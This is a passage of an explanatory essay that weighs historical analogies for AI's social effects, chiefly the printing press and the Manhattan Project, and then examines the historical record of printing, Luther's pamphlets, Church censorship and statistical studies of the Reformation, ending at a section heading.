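# Historical analogies for AI disruption: the printing press, the Manhattan Project and the pace of technological change

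## What the comparisons claim and how they are meant to work

People often use historical analogies to predict how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect society. They take an earlier technology whose consequences are known, point to ways in which AI resembles it, and conclude that AI will have similar consequences. The past episode is called the source case and the present one the target case. Two source cases are especially common, the printing press and the Manhattan Project. Johannes Gutenberg assembled the press in about 1450, and many writers credit it with breaking the Catholic Church's hold on religious authority. The Manhattan Project was the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb before governments had agreed on any way to control it.

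In these arguments "AI" mostly means the large language model, a program that developers train on an enormous body of text to predict which fragment of a word is likely to come next. *AI is (not) the new* (Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton, 2026) stresses that such a model composes a probable answer instead of looking one up in a particular source, as a search engine or library catalogue helps a reader to do. It can also translate, summarise, draft letters and write computer code. Companies also sell these models as agents, which work towards a goal step by step with little supervision. The economist Lionel Page (2026), in *Power to the laypeople!*, assumes that anyone with a smartphone can now consult a model on almost any subject. A few companies build the most capable systems, called frontier models. By June 2026 Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI as the most highly valued frontier developer,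 at $965 billion, according to Palladium's *The Rival Theologies of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Other developers publish models for anyone to download.

### The three claims

People who compare AI to the printing press claim that AI will do to today's authorities what the press did to the Church. The comparison concerns interpretive authority, the recognised right to say what a text or doctrine means. The Catholic clergy held it for scripture, and judges, doctors and scientists hold something like it now. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, gave a hopeful version in Brookings' *Gutenberg's message to the AI era* (2024), arguing that cheap printing freed information from "the priestly and powerful" and that AI also redistributes power. Samuel Hammond's version, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), is darker. Hammond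 starts from the English Civil War of the 1640s, when Parliament lost its legal control of the presses and religious dissenters used them to find one another and organise against the Church. He thinks AI could push liberal democracies into either a surveillance state or collapse. In the World Economic Forum's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), a session at Davos in January, the historian Yuval Noah Harari pointed out that no human can remember every word of every Jewish book but an AI easily can. He asked what would become of a faith founded on scripture once a machine knew that scripture best. On this view, authority passes to the machine instead of scattering among readers. People who say that AI will break up authority can therefore mean either that it will fragment or that it will move, and evidence that it is fragmenting does not show that it is moving to AI.

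Comparisons with the Manhattan Project claim that AI resembles the bomb in its danger, its urgency or the way a state should organise the work, and somebody can accept one of these claims and reject the rest. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) argues that the dangers are alike because both technologies have peaceful and hostile uses and both carry a risk of irreversible catastrophe. It also concedes a large difference, since fission needs rare materials and complex plants, while a model spreads cheaply once its developer has released the weights, the learned numbers that make it work. The White House made the comparison in urgency and organisation in November 2025, in the order that launched the Genesis Mission, a programme for AI in science. The order says the country needs an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", which is a call to action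 rather than a prediction about what AI will do. It is also a less complete plan for organising research than the Manhattan Project was, since, as Scientific American noted, it set out no defined budget.

The claim about speed is that companies release AI systems faster than legislatures, churches, courts, agencies and international bodies can weigh the issues and reach binding decisions. The complaint is older than AI, and legal scholars call it the pacing problem. A columnist in Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) compared AI with Gutenberg's press, which took decades to spread across Europe, so institutions had time to consider it and govern what it printed. The columnist wrote of AI, "There is no such luxury now." Wheeler thinks that industrial-era government structures cannot cope with AI that improves itself, and Makrehchi suspects that treaties, which worked for arms control, may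 be too slow. Harari told the leaders at Davos that in ten years somebody else will have decided for them whether AIs may act as persons in markets, courts and churches.

The claim about speed is that one process runs faster than another. This can be tested with dates, so the claim does not really need an analogy, but the result depends largely on which dates are used. A company can deploy a model in a day, but diffusion, the spread of the technology into regular use, takes longer, and many of the effects a parliament might want to debate appear only as it spreads.

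Industrialisation, the combustion engine and electricity also serve as analogies for AI. Pope Leo XIV signed *Magnifica humanitas*, the encyclical on AI that he presented in May 2026, on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the workers of the Industrial Revolution. As Palladium points out, the date suggests that the Pope ranks AI with industrialisation. *En 1487, el Papa advirtió sobre los terribles riesgos de la imprenta* (2026), an article on the Spanish technology site Xataka, instead sets the encyclical beside the bull in which Innocent VIII praised the press and required Church approval for what it printed. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, whom Iskander Rehman quotes in Engelsberg Ideas' *Making sense of the AI revolution*, prefers the combustion engine and electricity, general-purpose technologies that most of the economy uses and whose effects depend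 on many later inventions and reorganisations. The choice of analogy partly determines the conclusion, since someone who starts from electricity will expect decades of gradual adjustment, while someone who starts from the bomb will expect a crisis within a few years.

### How an analogical argument works

Philosophers write the argument in three lines. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) amounts to this:

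1. The source case resembles the target case in certain known respects.
2. The source case has a further feature.
3. So the target case has that feature too, or one like it.

An argument by analogy never establishes its conclusion with certainty, and good and bad arguments share the same form. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing a synthetic compound whose chemical structure resembled morphine's. It made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. Schaumann guessed that it might also share morphine's narcotic effects, and trials on animals and then on people showed that it was an effective painkiller. People who inferred that Mars had canals, because lines on its surface resembled canals on Earth, reasoned the same way but were wrong.

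Counting similarities does not separate good analogies from bad ones. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", among swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", among line segments. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but nobody concludes that congruent line segments do, because the likeness, though real, has nothing to do with gathering.

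An argument from analogy needs a link, within the source case, between the features the two cases share and the feature it carries over to the target case. Mary Hesse, writing in 1966, set the two cases out as two columns, with similarities running across and causal relations running down each column. She required that a causal relation connect the similarities to the carried feature, and that no essential cause in the source case be shown to be missing from the target case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample to the causal requirement. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity and predicted from them that lightning, too, would be attracted by points, though he knew of no cause connecting those properties to the attraction. But Franklin's next sentence was "Let the experiment be made," and nobody can first test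 AI's effects on a separate society.

Paul Bartha's two conditions, from 2010, are looser and suit historical cases better. The first, prior association, requires a clear connection in the source case between the similarities and the feature carried over to the target, whether that connection is a cause, an explanation or a strong correlation. The second, potential for generalization, requires reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target case. It fails if there is a critical disanalogy, meaning a difference between the two cases that bears on the conclusion. Gutenberg's press used ink and a language model does not, but this difference does not count as a disanalogy.

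The philosopher John Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, doubts that any such list of conditions will ever be complete. Even a causal link can mislead. Heat does flow from hot bodies to cold ones much as a fluid would, but physicists once wrongly concluded from this that heat, like a fluid, was a substance whose total quantity never changes. For Norton, an analogy supports a conclusion only to the extent that some fact about the world warrants the step from one case to the other, and anyone using the analogy has to find out whether there is such a fact.

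### A worked example

The printing claim, cut down to its bones, looks like this:

1. Printing made it much cheaper to copy texts.
2. After printing spread, religious authority in western Europe fragmented.
3. AI makes it much cheaper to write texts.
4. So the authority of today's experts and institutions will fragment.

Few people dispute the claims about cost. According to figures in Daily Maverick, presses in some 250 to 280 towns had printed perhaps 20 million volumes by 1500, for a continent of around 70 million people. Makrehchi describes AI as driving the marginal cost of drafting, translating and summarising towards zero. But the argument also depends on an unstated assumption that cheap copying caused the fragmentation. This is Bartha's prior association, and it is the step that needs evidence, because one event can follow another without resulting from it.

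Writers disagree about how much printing mattered. *The King and the Swarm*, an essay in First Things, says print "accelerated" the fragmentation of Latin Christendom, which leaves room for other causes. Qadri and colleagues go further, distinguishing structural consequences, which follow from how a technology works, from contingent ones, which depend on institutions and choices. They argue that the press's thousands of identical copies were a structural consequence, while the split in the Church was contingent because it depended on movements to translate scripture into everyday languages and on local princes who protected the reformers. If they are right, the argument about AI needs to identify a modern counterpart to the princes, which people who make the argument seldom do.

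Even if cheap copying was the main thing that weakened the clergy, the argument must still show that cheap writing would have a similar effect. Rehman notes that the press reproduced what human authors had written, whereas AI can produce new text. Whether this difference undermines the analogy depends on *how* cheap copying weakened the clergy. If it let a single dissenter reach many thousands of readers, AI is a poor match, since cheap writing does not give anybody an audience. The match is much better if copying worked by letting lay people read for themselves, as the reformer William Tyndale hoped it would. In a passage quoted in The Argument's *Are you there Grok?*, Tyndale promised to make "the boy that drives the plow" know more scripture than the churchman he was arguing with. Ownership of the machines also differs. Printers set up shop in hundreds of towns, while Makrehchi observes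 that everyone can use AI but only a few large firms produce it. That could point to more centralised authority, the reverse of the conclusion in line 4.

One can reach line 4 without Gutenberg. Page argues that experts enjoy a kind of market power because their audience finds it hard to check what they assert, and that AI makes checking easier. The example is Didier Raoult, the French scientist who promoted hydroxychloroquine against COVID-19 on the basis of small, badly designed studies. In 2020 few lay people could judge those studies, and today a chatbot will explain the evidence in plain language. Page's argument may be wrong (the chatbot may have biases too, a worry that Page takes up), but it rests on a mechanism that researchers can observe now, not on what happened in the sixteenth century.

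### What would count as evidence

How much evidence an analogy needs depends on its purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes analogies meant to show that a conclusion is probable from those meant to show only that it deserves investigation. Rehman defends historical analogies on the second ground, arguing that they should raise new questions and possibilities, and that critics who list the imperfections of each one miss the point. This defence is fair for careful users, but it does not cover the people whom the book historian Sonja Drimmer criticises in *The Printing Press Democratized Knowledge* (2025), who repeat that slogan to promote AI and leave out the harms from its energy use, labour practices and surveillance. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* makes a broader complaint, that forecasts in which superhuman AI transforms all of society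 at once are more likely to lead clever readers astray than to guide public action. Qadri and colleagues warn that loose comparisons can also mislead regulators, who may design rules for the wrong property of AI if they do not know which property of the press the comparison rests on.

Several kinds of evidence are relevant to whether a historical analogy supports a forecast, and each is useful for a different question. Even conclusive proof that print split the Church would show nothing about language models, and data on how fast people take up chatbots do not show whether those people have stopped believing their doctors.

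| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Documents from the time, such as decrees, letters and memoranda | What did people do, in what order, and what did they think the technology was doing? | Would events have gone the same way without it? |
| Statistics across many towns | Did places with early presses turn Protestant more often than similar places without them? | Would the same link hold for AI? |
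| Feature-by-feature comparison | Which conditions of the source case exist today, and which are missing? | How much did each condition matter? |
| Case study of a single episode | How did one step lead to the next? | Was the episode typical or a freak? |
| Scored predictions | How often do forecasts from analogies come true? | Is this particular analogy one of the good ones? |
| Adoption data | How fast do people and firms take a technology up? | What does the technology do to them? |
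| Record of institutional response | How long did legislatures, courts, churches and agencies take to reach a binding decision? | Would a quicker decision have been a better one? |

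## Printing and the Church's authority in the historical record

The analogy between the printing press and AI depends on the claim that cheap copying weakened the Church, which historians have debated for decades. Most of their evidence comes from the German-speaking lands between about 1450, when Gutenberg began to print with movable type, and 1563, when the Council of Trent completed the Church's response to the Protestants.

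### What the Church controlled before print

The western Church used the Vulgate, a Latin Bible that was mostly Jerome's work. Perhaps one German in twenty could read at all, and far fewer could read Latin. But the Strasbourg printer Johann Mentelin published a complete German Bible in 1466, and other printers had added seventeen more editions by the time Martin Luther began his own translation. The Church therefore did not simply keep scripture from the laity, but lay people had no standing to say what a disputed verse meant. That authority belonged to the pope, church councils and the theologians they recognised.

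Most people learned their religion by listening, so control of preaching probably mattered more than control of books. A council in 1215 had forbidden anyone to preach without the authority of the pope or a bishop. Ada Palmer, a historian of censorship at the University of Chicago, says in Clearer Thinking's *Content moderation and its dis-content-moderators* (2022) that the authorities were good at policing sermons because they decided who got a pulpit. Theology faculties, whose universities mostly held papal charters, ruled on whether an opinion was heretical. The scarcity of books also helped the professors. According to Ulm's *Gutenberg, or How the Curriculum Broke (and Reassembled Itself)* (2026), lecturers dictated and students copied, so a student seldom had a second text to check the lecturer against.

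A bishop, an inquisitor or a council could also declare somebody a heretic, and the local ruler then carried out the sentence, as happened to the Bohemian preacher Jan Hus at the Council of Constance in 1415. Inquisitors had no police or prisons of their own and had to borrow both locally, as Palmer explains in Conversations with Tyler's *Ada Palmer on Viking Metaphysics, Contingent Moments, and Censorship* (2023). If a prince refused to help, a condemnation had little effect.

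### The Church as the printers' customer

Churchmen welcomed the press at first and were among its best customers. The oldest dated piece of European printing from type is an indulgence from the autumn of 1454, before Gutenberg had finished the Bible. An indulgence was a certificate that remitted some of the punishment due for sin, and the Church increasingly granted it in return for money. Indulgences were ideal work for printers because they were single sheets, ordered in bulk in advance, with a gap for the buyer's name. According to Bagchi's *Printing, Propaganda, and Public Opinion*, the Mainz presses produced indulgences and calendars alongside their Bibles and psalters. Missals and papal bulls (formal letters from the pope) followed.

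Large books were much riskier, because the printer had to pay for all the paper before selling a copy. Gutenberg lost his workshop in 1455 because Johann Fust, who had lent the capital, sued for repayment. Fust then carried on successfully with Gutenberg's former assistant, Peter Schoeffer. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why Leonardo was a saboteur, Gutenberg went broke, and Florence was weird*, Palmer instead blames Gutenberg's ruin on distribution. She says he printed 300 Bibles in a small landlocked town, sold about seven and went bankrupt, as did the bank that took over the press. The surviving documents do not fit these details. In March 1455, before Gutenberg lost the workshop, Enea Silvio Piccolomini, the future Pope Pius II, reported that the printer was making 158 copies, or perhaps 180, and that all of them had buyers before the work was complete.

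Palmer's larger point, that the press caused several upheavals over 150 years as people found new uses for it, holds up better. Printers could mass-produce books but at first had no network for selling them, and many failed. The trade began to be profitable in Venice, where a printer could give ten copies to each of thirty captains sailing to different ports, and later at book fairs, where printers swapped stock. Palmer thinks printing didn't make reliable money until the 1490s, and fast distribution of pamphlets didn't develop until the 1510s.

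Palmer also proposes a general rule, the early adopter effect, that the first people to take up a new medium are those the old one shut out, because they have the most reason to make the effort to learn it. The rule fits the pamphleteers of the 1520s well, but not the first decades of printing, when the Church and then the propagandists of the emperor Maximilian I used the press as eagerly as anyone.

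### From Latin theses to German pamphlets

On 31 October 1517 Luther, a friar who taught theology at Wittenberg, sent the archbishop of Mainz ninety-five theses against the way preachers were selling indulgences. He wrote them in Latin, as propositions for a university debate. By the end of the year printers in Leipzig, Nuremberg and Basel had issued them, apparently on their own initiative. Palmer says they were in print in London within seventeen days, which looks too early, since the usual evidence that they reached England is a copy Erasmus sent to Thomas More in March 1518.

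The Theses were not printed in large numbers either. *Printing, Propaganda, and Martin Luther* (Edwards 1994) counts only four printings of Latin works by Luther in 1517. Printing of his work surged the next year, after he restated the argument in a few pages of German as the *Sermon on Indulgence and Grace*. The figures below are Edwards's counts of first editions and reprints in the German-speaking lands, excluding Bible translations.

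| Year | Printings of works by Luther | Share in German | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1517 | 6 | 33% | Ninety-five Theses (October) |
| 1518 | 87 | 47% | *Sermon on Indulgence and Grace* |
| 1519 | 170 | 63% | Luther debates Johann Eck at Leipzig |
| 1520 | 275 | 85% | Papal bull against Luther (June) |
| 1521 | 174 | 78% | Excommunication (January), Edict of Worms (May) |
| 1522 | 248 | 95% | German New Testament (September) |
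| 1523 | 390 | 89% | Peak year for Luther's works |
| 1524 | 232 | 91% | Luther's allies quarrel in print |
| 1525 | 237 | 89% | Peasants' War |

The average pamphlet had about thirty-two small pages and no binding. Edwards cites an estimate by Hans-Joachim Köhler, who led a project at Tübingen to collect the surviving pamphlets, that one probably cost around eight pence, which was a third of a journeyman's daily wage or the price of a hen. Pedlars could hide pamphlets under their clothes when an official appeared. Because carriage was expensive and there was no copyright, printers seldom sent a pamphlet far. Printers in other towns who got a copy reprinted it and sold it locally. Luther's works could therefore spread across the empire without anybody organising it.

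Köhler estimates that printers in the German-speaking lands issued about 10,000 pamphlet editions between 1500 and 1530, nearly three-quarters of them from 1520 to 1526. That would be more than 6.6 million copies in those seven years, for a population of perhaps 12 million. The number of copies is much less certain than the number of editions because it rests on a guess of roughly a thousand copies per edition.

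The order in which people read these works also mattered. Edwards found that almost everything by Luther that Strasbourg's presses published in German before the middle of 1520 was pastoral: sermons on marriage and baptism, advice on confession and prayer. Readers there knew Luther as an earnest pastor before they knew him as an enemy of the papacy. His attacks came in the second half of 1520. In *To the Christian Nobility of the German Nation*, written in German, he directly challenged the Church's interpretive authority by denying that the clergy formed a separate spiritual class and that the pope alone could interpret scripture.

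Rome had taken more than two and a half years to rule formally on Luther. On 15 June 1520 Pope Leo X published the bull *Exsurge Domine*, which censured forty-one of Luther's statements, and the ceremony in Rome included a burning of Luther's books, according to Bridwell Library's *Papal Bull Listing Luther’s Errors*. Leo gave Luther sixty days to recant and forbade Catholics to read or own his works. The Church used printers to publicise the ruling, and the Museum of the Bible's *Pope Leo X Bull against Martin Luther* describes an edition that was one of the first books printed in Ingolstadt. The Church's enemies printed the bull too. By early November the knight Ulrich von Hutten had published an edition at Strasbourg with the papal arms on the title page, his own hostile notes and a request that Leo keep his bulls to himself, according to the catalogue entry for Pitts Theology Library's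 *Bvlla decimi Leonis, contra errores Martini Lutheri, & sequacium*. Luther burned a copy of the bull at Wittenberg on 10 December, and Leo excommunicated him on 3 January 1521.

That April, Luther appeared at Worms before the imperial diet, the assembly of the empire's princes and cities. Bagchi points out that officials demanded that he retract his books, not the ideas in them. Luther refused, arguing that popes and councils had often erred and that only scripture or evident reason could settle the matter. In May, Emperor Charles V issued the Edict of Worms, which outlawed Luther and banned his books.

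Bagchi's comparison of 1520 with 1523 shows that the ban failed over three years, but Luther's printings fell by more than a third in 1521. He published about as many new works that year as the year before (26 against 27). The drop was in reprints, as one would expect if the ban had frightened some printers, and reprints soon recovered.

### The German New Testament

Luther spent the ten months after Worms hiding at the Wartburg, a castle owned by Frederick the Wise, elector of Saxony, and translated the New Testament there. The first printing, in September 1522, was between 3,000 and 5,000 copies. It sold out at once, although an unbound copy cost half a gulden, or two weeks' wages for a baker. Edwards counts about forty-three editions by the end of 1525 and estimates at least 86,000 copies.

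Luther meant to guide readers of his New Testament translation, the book people usually have in mind when they say that print let everyone read the Bible for themselves. In the preface, he wrote that earlier commentators had so confused Christians that the simple reader needed guidance. Of the 298 notes in the margins, 126 pressed his teaching on faith and law or attacked the papacy or monasticism. He told readers which books of the New Testament were the noblest, called the letter of James "a true letter of straw" and put it at the end of the contents page without a number. In Romans 3:28, he wrote that people become righteous "solely" through faith, a word that is in neither the Greek nor the Latin. In the pictures for Revelation, the dragon and the whore of Babylon wore the pope's triple crown.

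Hieronymus Emser, chaplain to the Catholic Duke George of Saxony, replied in 1523 with a long book that went through the mistranslations and slanted notes in Luther's translation. He complained, for example, that Luther had changed "they have all sinned" to "they are all sinners", which makes sin a permanent state that baptism and confession cannot remove. Emser had a point, and the argument had changed in that two scholars were now disputing a verse of Paul in German, in front of anyone who could buy or borrow the books.

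Luther could not control how readers understood his works either. Edwards found that most of the Strasbourg authors who defended Luther in 1521 and 1522 had misunderstood his central doctrine. They thought he wanted people to obey God's law instead of the Church's, but he meant that nobody could earn salvation by obeying any law. In the autumn of 1524 Andreas Karlstadt, a colleague from Wittenberg, attacked Luther in print over the meaning of the Lord's Supper, which delighted Catholic writers. In 1525 peasants rose across much of Germany, and the same writers blamed Luther's books. Up to then printers had produced almost six reprints for every new work by Luther. From 1526 they produced about three, and printers in the south largely lost interest.

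### Why condemnation failed

Leipzig provides the clearest evidence that a determined ruler could shut down the trade at home, but that the business would go elsewhere. Its printers issued Luther's works 156 times between 1516 and 1520, more than those of any other town. Duke George then banned such books, and the total for the next five years fell to 15. By 1524 the printers were so desperate that the town council petitioned the duke on their behalf, explaining that they could not sell the books people wanted and could not even give away the Catholic ones they had in abundance. Between the same two periods, printings of Luther's works rose from 4 to 161 in Erfurt, from 113 to 300 in Wittenberg, and from 539 to 1,281 across all German-speaking lands.

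The empire had hundreds of territories and self-governing cities, so printing banned in one place could continue in another. Frederick the Wise protected Luther and let the Wittenberg presses keep printing. Charles V might have forced the princes into line, but he stayed away from Germany from 1521 to 1530, mostly because of his wars, and he needed the princes' money and troops. At the diet of Speyer in 1526, the princes and cities agreed that each would apply the Edict of Worms in a way it could justify to God and the emperor, which in practice let each decide whether to enforce it. City councils used the edict as it suited them. Bagchi cites Strasbourg, where an evangelical council used it against Johann Grüninger, a Catholic printer.

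Some printers worked out of belief, while others, such as Valentin Schumann in Leipzig, printed for both sides. Around half of the Reformation pamphlets lack an author, a printer, a place or a date, partly because of the danger. Palmer adds that printers employed the people who carried news between cities, so they heard of a conviction before anyone could arrive to arrest them. Her claim that the Inquisition never succeeded in arresting a printer goes too far. An inquisitor at Lyon convicted the printer Étienne Dolet of heresy in 1542. Dolet received a royal pardon, but after a second case the authorities in Paris burned him in 1546. In 1527 Duke George had Hans Hergot of Nuremberg executed, who had printed a pamphlet describing a communal utopia. Both men died because a secular government wanted them dead, whereas many governments did not want to execute printers of Luther's works.

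Catholic writers also published much less that ordinary people could read. Between 1518 and 1524 printers issued 544 German editions of works in which Luther attacked the old Church, and 122 German editions by all the Catholic controversialists combined. Most of the Catholic replies were in Latin. Edwards thinks that many churchmen disliked arguing about doctrine before the laity, since publishing a German pamphlet against Luther meant inviting ordinary readers to judge the matter, which these churchmen opposed. Bagchi warns that later collectors tended to keep works by famous authors, which could explain some of the imbalance, but the Leipzig petition suggests that much of it was real.

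Few people could read, but pamphlets mattered greatly because many others heard their contents. Bagchi describes pamphlets read aloud in company, sermons preached from books in the taverns of Basel, and pedlars who turned the contents into songs. Preachers mattered most. Mattheus Zell of Strasbourg claimed to have taught Luther's doctrines by word of mouth to more than three thousand people before writing them down. Köhler calls this a two-stage process, in which print reached preachers, teachers and officials, who told everyone else. It follows that losing control of pulpits damaged the Church's authority as much as losing control of books did, and town councils and princes decided who kept a pulpit.

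### Licensing, Trent and the Index

The Church regulated printing before Luther. In 1479 Sixtus IV authorised the University of Cologne to act against the printers and readers of heretical books. In a bull of 1487 Innocent VIII ordered printers everywhere to get approval before publishing, from the master of the sacred palace (the pope's theologian) in Rome and from the bishop elsewhere. Alexander VI repeated the order for several German archbishoprics in 1501.

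The fullest version of the Church's licensing rules for printed books came from Leo X on 4 May 1515, in the Fifth Lateran Council's *On printing books*. Leo first thanks God for an invention that lets people own many books at small expense, then complains of printers who sell works full of errors against the faith and attacks on the reputations of prominent people. From then on, nobody in any diocese was to print anything until the bishop or a competent delegate and the local inquisitor had examined it and signed a warrant. The examiners had to act free of charge and without delay, on pain of excommunication. An offending printer faced excommunication, a public burning of the books, a year's suspension from the trade and a fine of a hundred ducats towards St Peter's basilica, a building also funded by the indulgence that Luther attacked two years later.

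Leo's officials had the decree printed. The Morgan Library has a copy of that edition, *Bulla super impressione librorum*, in which a pasted slip corrects a mistake on the first page.

On paper, the Church had a complete licensing system before the Reformation started. The decree covered "any book or other writing of whatever kind", which must have included the Ninety-five Theses, but it had no effect on them. According to the Alexander S. Lawson Archive's *May 4*, the decree caused confusion outside Rome because one inquisitor could condemn a book that another had accepted. A more serious problem was that the Church relied on local officials to enforce the decree, and Wittenberg's officials worked for Frederick.

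Luther called for a general council in 1518. Popes were wary of councils, which had claimed authority over them in the previous century, and Charles V and the king of France were often at war. As a result, the Council of Trent did not open until 13 December 1545. It met in three periods (1545–1547, 1551–1552 and 1562–1563) and closed on 4 December 1563, forty-six years after the Ninety-five Theses.

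Early in its work, on 8 April 1546, the Council of Trent declared the Vulgate the authentic text for public use, forbade anyone to interpret scripture against the Church's interpretation, and required printers of religious books to obtain a licence and name the author. It later defined the Catholic position on justification and the sacraments, which left little room for compromise with the Protestants. In 1563 it ordered bishops to set up seminaries to train priests and to abolish the corrupt gains from indulgences, which had been Luther's original complaint.

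Paul III set up a central Roman Inquisition in 1542, and in 1559 Paul IV published the first Roman Index of Prohibited Books. The 1559 list was so severe that it banned everything by Erasmus, a sharp-tongued but loyal Catholic. Because of this severity, Pius IV replaced it in 1564 with a milder list drawn up at the request of the Council of Trent. Under the new rules, Catholics could own some books once a censor had removed the offending passages, but they needed written permission to read the Bible in their own language.

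The Church also learned to use print against the Protestants. In 1527 Emser published a Catholic New Testament in German that was largely Luther's translation with corrections, which infuriated Luther. Emser's successor, Johannes Cochlaeus, helped to pay for the printing of other Catholic authors and often begged for money from rulers who took little interest. By Edwards's counts, Catholic printing in German was weakest in the early 1540s, after Duke George died and Leipzig turned Protestant, and grew again towards 1555. That year the Jesuit Peter Canisius published a catechism that went through hundreds of editions.

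### What the censors looked for

Roman inquisitors believed that a reader who absorbed a small error about what happens to the bread at communion might go to hell forever. Palmer compares this with fear of an infection. In letters she has read, the inquisitors complain constantly of too little money, too few staff and an overwhelming number of Protestant books. They did much of their work in public view. Each approved book carried a notice of permission at the front, and owners could find passages inked over or cut out with scissors. Palmer thinks these marks served to remind Catholics that Protestant ideas were dangerous. She also argues that inquisitors in general tried harder to frighten people out of writing books than to destroy existing ones. They wanted authors to do as Descartes did when he withdrew a treatise from the publisher after Rome condemned Galileo in 1633.

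Church censors cared relatively little about some of the books that later readers find most radical. Palmer examined an early Index whose compilers had promised to print the names of arch-heretics in capitals, and found Protestant theologians, many of them minor, in capitals and Machiavelli in ordinary type. Inquisitors also wrote to one another that they need not bother with Lucretius, the Roman poet who explained the world in terms of atoms, because only learned people could read his poem, and those readers knew which parts were false.

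Palmer concludes from such cases that censors always worry about the wrong things. That is true if they are judged by what shaped the modern world. By the Church's own standard, the inquisitors of the 1550s had their priorities about right, because Protestant theology, unlike Lucretius, was taking whole countries away from Rome. They did not ignore Machiavelli either, since Paul IV's Index banned all his works.

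The decree of 1515 is the better example of a missed danger. Leo singled out translations into Latin from Hebrew, Greek, Arabic and Chaldean, as well as books in everyday languages. History of Information suggests that he may have been thinking of the quarrel over the scholar Johann Reuchlin, who had opposed a campaign to destroy Jewish books. The licensing procedure suited such learned books, from established printers who could wait for a signature. Anonymous pamphlets written, printed and sold while the news was fresh were much harder to catch.

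### What the Church lost and what it kept

*Exsurge Domine* was the last bull that a pope could issue fully confident that all of western Europe would accept it, as the World History Encyclopedia's article on the bull notes. By 1563 the pope had no say over doctrine in Scandinavia, England, Scotland or most of northern Germany. The Church had also lost control of the universities and pulpits there. Its condemnations now had effect only where the government agreed with them.

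The authority to interpret scripture that the Catholic Church lost was divided mostly among governments and the theologians they employed, and little of it went to individual readers. Henry VIII took over the English Church by act of Parliament in 1534, and the Peace of Augsburg of 1555 let each German prince choose between the Catholic and Lutheran faiths for his whole territory. Protestant rulers and city councils appointed ministers, approved official statements of belief and censored books. Printers who handled the work of Anabaptists, radicals who rejected infant baptism, could expect hostility from both Catholics and Protestants.

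The Church kept its position in Italy, Spain, Portugal, Bavaria and most of France and Poland. Its control of doctrine there was arguably tighter in 1563 than in 1500, when theologians argued fairly freely about justification and bishops mostly left the education of priests to chance. Print helped because Rome could now send the same catechism and, from 1570, the same missal to nearly every Catholic parish, which would have been impractical with scribes.

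### Did print cause it?

The German historian Bernd Moeller put one side of the argument into a slogan: without printing, no Reformation. The English historian A. G. Dickens mocked the extreme form of it as "Justification by Print Alone". The fullest case for print is *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), by the American historian Elizabeth Eisenstein, who stressed that she meant *an* agent and not the only one. Eisenstein thought that printing had three main effects:

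- Standardisation: readers in different cities could consult the same page, find the same error and write to the printer, who corrected it in the next edition.
- Preservation: a text that had decayed each time a scribe copied it could now survive in hundreds of copies, so knowledge accumulated. Eisenstein thought that this was possibly the most important effect.
- Spread: more people owned books, and one scholar could compare many of them without travelling.

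This is meant to explain why Luther's revolt against the Church lasted and spread when earlier heresies had not. Once thousands of copies were in circulation, no authority could collect them all, and both sides found it hard to retract positions they had published.

Adrian Johns, a British historian of science, attacked Eisenstein's starting point in *The Nature of the Book* (1998). Johns worked mainly on seventeenth-century London, where pirated and altered editions were so common that a buyer could not assume that a book was by its supposed author or had the right words in it. He argued that people later came to trust printed books as fixed and reliable because printers, booksellers, scholars and the Stationers' Company (the London guild that regulated the trade) had worked for generations to make them so, and that the press alone did not make them reliable. Johns and Eisenstein debated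 the question in the *American Historical Review* in 2002. Eisenstein replied, in essence, that Johns had judged early printing by a modern standard, when the fair comparison was with copying by hand.

Luther's career offers evidence for both Johns and Eisenstein. By 1525 he was complaining that printers stole his writings and rushed them out so carelessly that "I no longer recognize them", and he had begun to put a special woodcut mark on authorised editions. This supports Johns's argument that authors had to build trust that the press did not provide. Cochlaeus provides evidence for Eisenstein's view. He warned in 1533 that a heretical book could corrupt somebody who picked it up fifty years later, and he thought that the writings of Hus and the English reformer John Wycliffe had misled Luther in this way. But those writings had lasted a century as manuscripts, so heresy could survive without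 printers.

Johns accepted that printing mattered and disputed only the claim that its effects were inherent in the technology. A reader can agree with him and still think the pamphlets of the 1520s were decisive, as long as the explanation includes the people who printed, vouched for, preached from and protected them.

The best check on the causal claim is to compare reformers who had some of Luther's advantages but lacked others. The Hussites had no press, but they did have protectors. After Constance burned Hus, nobles and towns in Bohemia took up arms and beat off a series of crusades. In 1436, a century before the German princes got their terms, they won the Church's consent to give lay people the wine as well as the bread at communion. Their success is a serious problem for the view that a religious revolt needed printing to survive, though they won few lasting followers outside the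 Czech lands. The Florentine friar Girolamo Savonarola had presses in the 1490s, but Palmer says that his pamphlets circulated only around Florence and neighbours such as Siena and Pisa, and took months to get further. He also lost the support of the city's government, which put him to death in 1498. Luther had the presses, a quicker distribution network and a friendly prince. Venice was one of the greatest printing centres in Europe, yet it remained Catholic.

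Judging from these cases, political protection mattered most to whether a movement survived, and print mattered most to how far and how fast it spread. The cases are few and differed in many other ways, so economists have turned to comparing large numbers of towns.

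## What statistics on cities show about printing and the Reformation

By 1600, 30% of the European cities that had a printing press in 1500 were Protestant, compared with 35% of those without one. The economist Jared Rubin calculated these figures for 756 cities in *Printing and Protestants* (2011). At face value, they suggest that printing did nothing for the Reformation.

Simple comparisons of cities with and without presses mislead because printers preferred large cities, and many of the largest were in Italy, Spain and France, which stayed mostly Catholic. Among cities of at least 10,000 people, 25% of those with presses became Protestant, compared with 16% of those without. Among smaller cities, the figures were 37% with presses and 39% without. These gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

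### Why a simple comparison misleads

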